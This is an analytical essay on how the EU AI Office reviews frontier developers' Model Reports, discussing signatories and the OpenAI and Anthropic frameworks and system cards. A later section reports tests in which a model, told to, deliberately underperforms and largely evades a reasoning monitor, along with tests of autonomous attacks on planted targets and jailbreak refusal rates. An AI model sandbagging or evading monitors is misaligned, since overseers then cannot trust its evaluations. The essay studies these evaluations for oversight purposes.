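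The AI Office also has little information about how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings on biological risk, before and after release. This weakens the part of the report that lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. A company that does not monitor how people use its model is unlikely to notice when one of those conditions occurs.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

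- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they resist biological misuse;
- match each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The named responses would make the reversal check easier, since the reviewer could see what the company would have done if a result had been worse. A standard format would help most in comparing companies, but it would not make the evidence stronger. Even the large wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive. If every company reported results like that in the same format, the AI Office could compare them easily and still not know how much the models help.

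Companies could adopt some of the recommendations on their own, but others depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Similar gaps probably exist for other risks, most likely for manipulation, because companies have few established tests for it.

### The scenario that nobody wrote

All of these checks start from what the company wrote down. Suppose the invented company never considered an attack on a supplier that all 20 hospitals share. It could test every step of its scenario and support every number, and a reviewer would find no sign of the omission. A report also cannot include what the company does not know. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

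Unlike any single company, the AI Office receives every signatory's report, so it can combine the scenarios into one list and check each report against it. Suppose that eight signatories each have a 30% chance of thinking of the shared supplier. If they work independently, the chance that at least one includes it is 94% (1 − 0.7⁸).

In practice, companies do not work independently. They hire from the same small field and read the same research, and several may start from METR's sample scenarios, which do not cover manipulation. A scenario missing from one report is therefore more likely to be missing from the others too. Comparing reports is a good way to find one company's omissions, but the Scientific Panel and incident records are probably more useful for finding those that all the companies share.

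The AI Office can also compare numbers across reports. The amount of ransomware damage without AI does not depend on which company estimates it, so if one report assumed 40 attacks a year and another assumed 400 for the same kind of target, at least one would probably be wrong. Differences in the estimated damage each model adds are harder to interpret, because the models differ.

When the AI Office finds a gap in one company's report, it cannot simply send that company another's confidential scenario. It could ask a general question, such as whether the company had considered attacks through shared suppliers, or publish a description of the risk without naming a source. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to draw on information from the AI Office when they identify risks, so they would then have to take the published description into account.

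A company may deliberately omit a scenario because testing it would delay the release. In an information request, the AI Office could ask which scenarios the company rejected and why. Staff can also report possible violations through the AI Office's secure Whistleblower Tool. Even a deliberate omission would not always be a breach, because the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios.

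### Discretion, burden and secrecy

Critics mainly complain that signatories choose their own scenarios, tests and limits, and then judge their own results. Murray and colleagues' objection to capability triggers and GovAI's concern about comparability both relate to this complaint. On a related point, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch.

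Signatories have only as much discretion as the AI Office allows. A company that knows it will have to defend its 7% has a reason to look for better evidence before it files. But the office has to ask for that defence, and the public accounts do not show that it has questioned the reasoning in any particular report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months of enforcement will shape whether providers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. Those choices could also affect companies that have not signed, because the Code informs how the Commission assesses their alternative ways of complying, as GovAI points out.

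Providers can reasonably object to the burden, since each question from the AI Office takes up the time of engineers and risk specialists who would otherwise be testing the next model. Asking for evidence on every step of every scenario would also encourage companies to write fewer scenarios. The reversal check reduces the number of questions. In the hospital example, it cuts a long list to two, about extortion and about stolen passwords. The company should be able to answer these quickly if it has kept the records the Code requires. If it cannot, the problem is probably its record-keeping.

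Secrecy is a more serious concern. In March 2026, before the enforcement powers applied, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Providers have good reasons for caution, because model weights are among their most valuable assets and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak, whatever confidentiality rules apply.

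The AI Office can reduce that risk by asking only for the access it needs. The extortion test needs only an ordinary connection to the model, and checking the experts' written reasons needs no access to it. The Implementing Regulation supports this approach by requiring access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

Providers may also worry that a competitor's advisers could see their evaluations. A company that faces a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file on the case, normally without redactions. The file could include another provider's evaluations if the Commission had used them to show the state of the art. These advisers are not allowed to share the documents with their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. The rules cover documents that the Commission obtained for the proceedings, so it is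 unclear whether they cover a Model Report that another provider had filed earlier under the Code. The Commission could settle this in its guidance. Until it does, a cautious signatory has a reason to put less detail in its report and wait for the AI Office to ask for more.

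## How developers first responded

Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders have to judge developers' first responses from who signed the Code, what companies publish about their Frameworks, and the system cards released with new models.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list of 9 September 2026 has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. At least one company on the April 2026 list, Accexible, is no longer there. The Commission's page does not explain why names are added or removed.

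The list of signatories probably overstates how many companies owe a Model Report. According to the European Commission, signing the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither build nor plan to build a model with systemic risk. A company on the list may therefore not have signed that chapter, or may have no Model Report to file.

xAI announced its choice on 31 July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Of the three chapters, it accepted the one with by far the heaviest duties for a frontier developer.

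Meta had refused to sign the Code two weeks earlier. On 18 July, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). His reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

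Kaplan's point about scope has some merit. The Code adds risk tiers, safety margins and a report to the AI Office at release, none of which Article 55 mentions. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta still has to meet Article 55 and now has no agreed template for doing so. Meta may have preferred that position because a company outside the Code can argue about what the Act requires, while a signatory that misses a Measure has broken a written promise.

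Other developers signed despite their doubts. The Decoder reports that Mistral was among the European companies that had asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, and that the Commission declined. Anthropic announced that it would sign because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, but added the condition "if thoughtfully implemented".

### Company frameworks in 2025

Several developers already had safety frameworks when the Code came out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight companies with the Code's requirements. The frameworks it used came from different moments:

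| Company | Framework | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

The other three companies were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which is on the Commission's list of signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their frameworks before the final Code existed, so any gaps between those documents and the Code show where the companies started and cannot count as breaches. Meta's framework is dated four days before the company refused to sign the Code, which suggests that it objected to the Code's terms more than to having a framework.

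Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares how developers find risks and write scenarios (Measures 2.1 and 2.2), and its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers the release decision (Measure 4.2). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) includes an entry on a framework whose levels are called High and Critical, the names OpenAI uses. That framework had two indicators for each type of risk, nearly all of them qualitative, and "no clear mapping" from the indicators to specific tests or numerical thresholds. It described the level of capability that would worry the company, but a reader could not tell which test result would show that a model had reached it.

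The same framework matched each indicator with the safeguards that would apply, up to a halt in development at the Critical level. It therefore specified the last step, from threshold to response, better than the middle steps.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The document serves as the public summary of the Framework that the company gives the AI Office. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as OpenAI's own policy and sometimes uses different definitions.

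The new document covers the Code's four specified risks. It defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including a risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The invented hospital campaign, at EUR 100 million, would fall far short of the financial figure, but an attack on 20 hospitals could still qualify if it caused more than 50 deaths. The definition gives these cases only as examples, so it does not rule out smaller harms, but a team that treated the figures as a cut-off would miss frequent, medium-sized attacks.

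OpenAI also makes a commitment that the Code leaves implicit. It promises evaluations that "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling", and separately promises to compare the model's capabilities with its thresholds and to test its safeguards. If OpenAI keeps the first promise, it should be able to show in its Model Reports which scenario each targeted test concerns. The document does not include the scenarios.

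For cyber offence, the tiers work as follows:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** the model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3:** the model, with tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

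The five invented hospital criminals belong in Tier 2. The chemical and biological tiers follow a similar pattern. The second of them measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, whereas the Code leaves the baseline open. OpenAI's measured contribution therefore does not shrink if a competitor's model already helps novices.

OpenAI has no such tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four specified risks. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release. That is a reasonable view of the science, and METR had not managed to write manipulation scenarios for its template either. Unless the confidential Framework contains a manipulation tier that the summary omits, OpenAI has a gap here, which it acknowledges fairly openly.

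To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers its scale and probability, the safeguards and "appropriate safety margins". It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has done so. It promises to record a justification for each model and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This commitment closely follows Measure 7.2. The document sets no numerical limit on acceptable harm, and the Code does not require one.

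### Where OpenAI's promises are looser than the Code

OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report, which also serves as the "transparency report" that California requires. OpenAI's published promises about these reports differ from the Code in ways that could change what the AI Office receives.

| Topic | The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most capable models | Update the report at least every six months | Decide every six months whether to update it |
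| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Incidents that can require an update | Serious incidents and near misses, including some with similar models | A serious incident, given as an example |
| Outside evaluators | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

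The second row matters most, because if OpenAI gave an existing model new tools, the Code's exception would no longer apply but OpenAI's might. Something similar happened on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI added an appendix to its card for GPT-6 Astra about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A new product of this kind may also be a material change in how the model is integrated into AI systems, which Measure 7.6 lists as a ground for an update. OpenAI may well have updated its confidential report, but the public framework gives outsiders no firm reason to expect that.

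These differences are between a summary and the Code, and a signatory remains bound by the Code. The unredacted Framework may also be stricter. OpenAI could remove the doubt by copying the Code's wording, since it already cites Appendix 2.2 for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI will assess the document at least once every 12 months and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

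### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. According to Anthropic's transparency page, it is the company's compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and it covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The quoted phrase does not name the Code, but these risks match the four in the Code.

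Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They do not cover cyber offence, which appears in the compliance framework, so a reader who wants to know how Anthropic decides that a cyber risk is acceptable has to start with that less well-known document.

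Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe threat models, safeguards and the overall level of risk, and explain whether the company should continue developing and deploying its systems given those risks. Independent outsiders can review them. The reports resemble the justification in a Model Report more than a typical system card does, but they cover the company's systems together, while a Model Report normally covers one model.

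California's law partly explains this openness. It makes developers publish a framework, whereas the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary for dealing with systemic risk. The same is true of reports on individual models. OpenAI's framework separates the Model Report from the "details" it publishes in system cards, so a card is the best public evidence of what a report might contain, but not a reliable guide to everything in it.

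### Two risks in one system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Together, the two documents let a reader follow two of the Code's specified risks from scenario to release. In the table, "shown" means that OpenAI states the link, and "implied" means that the reader has to infer it.

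| Link in the chain | Cyber offence | Chemical and biological risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | Shown briefly: a worm, an attack on critical infrastructure, an intrusion into the financial system, and harm that the model causes on its own | Partly shown: a novice with a known pathogen, an expert with a new one; OpenAI withholds the detailed scenarios |
| Tests | Shown: benchmarks, attacks on a real browser and operating system, outside tests by Irregular | Shown: four tests for the High level, four for Critical (three of them new), outside tests by SecureBio |
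| Tests matched to the scenario | Implied | Shown for particular bottlenecks, such as laboratory troubleshooting |
| Elicitation | Shown: top reasoning effort, web access, up to 64 subagents, no hints from experts | Shown: a version trained not to refuse in several tests; refusals counted as correct answers in others |
| Threshold | Shown: Critical, reached | Shown: High, reached as a precaution; Critical, not reached |
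| Reason for release | Shown: the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Shown: the High-level safeguards stay in place |

### Cyber risk: strong tests, distant scenarios

OpenAI ran a broad set of cyber tests and was candid about their limitations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled from its training. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

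The attacks on real software are the most persuasive evidence. Experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, using a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It then adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it took up to 12 hours to develop an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control.

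Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved 9 of 10 longer attack scenarios at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system were too few. It instead chose the stricter classification. In August, it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

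The link between the capability results and the scenarios is harder to follow. OpenAI says it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need in each scenario, but it reports the capability results by benchmark. Readers have to work out what each result means for a power grid or a bank.

Neither the browser attack nor the operating-system attack would spread from one machine to the next by itself, as a worm does. The first worked when the browser opened a malicious file, and the second needed an existing account on the machine. An attacker might combine them with a flaw that works remotely. Irregular found that Astra could discover such a flaw, which let an unauthenticated user read and change data in a widely used cloud database, but this still doesn't demonstrate a worm. The evidence is even further from demonstrating an attack on industrial control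 systems, because the targets OpenAI names are mostly browsers, operating systems, phones, databases and the software that isolates programs from each other.

The expert-led tests also differ from OpenAI's main misuse scenarios in who is acting. The tests barred human guidance because the threshold is about what the model can do alone, while the scenarios involve people, some of them well resourced. According to the card, most research of this kind pairs an agent with a person who steers it towards promising targets and away from dead ends. A state-backed team would do the same. The tests therefore fit the threshold well but may understate what such a team could achieve. Astra reached the highest level anyway, so any understatement did not affect its classification, but it could affect a judgement about how strong the safeguards need to be.

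### The reason for releasing a Critical model

The developer released the model despite its Critical classification, but the classification changed the argument for release, which was now based on what the safeguards prevent rather than on what the model cannot do.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Only a small group of testers initially gets the advanced cyber capabilities. To test whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative, OpenAI recreated conditions like those of the July breach at Hugging Face and planted tempting targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of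 tests, while Astra never did.

These are real improvements, but even a low failure rate can add up over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, the other layers would catch some of the successes, and the test prompts are unusually hard. Still, the scenario depends on how many attempts an attacker gets before OpenAI closes the account, which refusal rates do not measure. The card partly addresses this with a second kind of test, in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

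On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI added more about the limits of its alignment tests. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That caveat applies to the zero result in the planted-target test.

The card's threat model also includes the theft of trusted users' accounts and the use of access outside its approved scope. GovAI had found that companies evaluated trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, so this is a good sign, at least for cyber offence.

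OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Model Report must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and OpenAI says in its framework that it makes such estimates for cyber offence. The AI Office should be able to see the estimate that connects the test scores to the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient.

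### Biological risk: a clearer route from test to threshold

The biological part of the card explains its tests more fully. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices who want to make a known pathogen struggle mainly with hands-on laboratory skills and troubleshooting. It runs four tests of those abilities and, for each, states what score would cause concern and where that score came from.

On a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what the best fifth of them achieved, and Astra scored 55.8%. On another test, Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold. It passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

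One of those passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The mark was 80% on 60 questions about tacit knowledge, and Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because an attacker might get past the refusals. A company that used the lower figure without disclosing the choice would have reported that its model was below the mark. Readers can see this only because the card reports both figures, as McCaslin and colleagues would want.

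The evidence that Astra is not Critical is thinner. The concern at that level is that a model could help an expert develop a new pathogen, or complete the whole engineering process by itself. OpenAI names five bottlenecks: coming up with ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and automation. All four of its Critical tests, three of them new, concern design. For example, the model must predict how a mutation affects a protein, or which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which animals' receptors. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein task, where the threshold was 0.60, and at most 0.45 on the coronavirus task, where it was 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that this was difficult.

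The conclusion about a much longer process therefore rests mostly on a low result on design. The argument can still work if design is the step that stops experts, since failure at one necessary step stops the attack, but not if an expert could do the design work and needed the model for something else. SecureBio's tests go beyond these four and suggest some progress. Astra was the first model it had tested that could generate designable proteins within the task's time and computing limits. One response received full marks for evading the screening of DNA orders, though reviewers doubted that it would work reliably in practice.

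OpenAI has not published the detailed scenarios, since they could help an attacker, but it shared the High-level ones with selected outsiders. Developers have less reason to omit such scenarios from a confidential Model Report.

### A model that could hide its abilities

All the low scores reflect Astra's abilities only if it was trying. To test whether a monitor would notice if it wasn't, OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on purpose. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

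Nobody saw Astra hold back without being instructed to. A version trained not to refuse scored about the same on the new biological design tests, which is mildly reassuring, though that version could in principle hold back too. In a separate test, a monitor that could see everything the model did caught almost all attempts at sabotage. Astra's ability to hold back weakens the biological conclusion without overturning it, and a safety margin should reflect this.

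It also matters for loss of control. Tier 2 in OpenAI's governance framework includes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra comes close to reliably evading monitoring of its reasoning, but falls short where monitors can see its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but had too little time to test whether it does so. Whether Astra is in Tier 2 is therefore a matter of judgement, and the tiers are still exploratory. In a borderline case like this, the reasoning in a Model Report would be more informative than the result.

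### Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons

Anthropic separates two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for weapons that already exist in some form and CB-2 for new ones. Over the summer of 2026, the company placed several models at CB-1 and none of the models discussed below at CB-2, but with shrinking confidence.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
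| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Not reached; risk no higher than that of Mythos 5 |

Anthropic added in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A month later, it justified the protections for Opus 5 partly by comparison with Mythos 5. It judged that the new model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, and so applied the same protections, known as ASL-3, as for the earlier Opus 4.8. The comparison saves work, as does the Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. But the doubt about Mythos 5 then also applies to Opus 5, and someone who reads only the Opus 5 judgement could easily miss it.

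On 1 September, Anthropic released its next model in two forms (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. One assessment must cover both under the Code's definition of a model, including the least restricted version.

MCNAIR's external review of the Mythos 5.1 decision describes the scenario behind CB-2 as a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic used automated tests and studies with people to assess whether the model could substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. In one automated test, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the model has to design RNA sequences. Outsiders can therefore see the scenario, the tests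 and the threshold, and the link between them depends on the claim that a lack of scarce expertise holds such a team back.

The commentator thezvi disputes that claim in *Claude Opus 4.8*, arguing that Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. The threat model used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers only those that can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card, a word thezvi considers misleading.

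The change may have decided the outcome for Mythos 5. A model that "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" sounds very much like one that can significantly help them, so Anthropic would have had a hard time keeping it below CB-2 under the old description. Anthropic can reply that the old wording was too loose, since a search engine also helps, and that a threshold should be based on the step that actually stops an attacker. That argument is fair if expertise is the main obstacle. MCNAIR's account, which includes accelerating experts, also suggests a somewhat broader test than the one thezvi criticises.

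Under the Code, a signatory may revise its tiers but must justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, so it can compare the old and new wording and ask Anthropic to apply both to the same test results.
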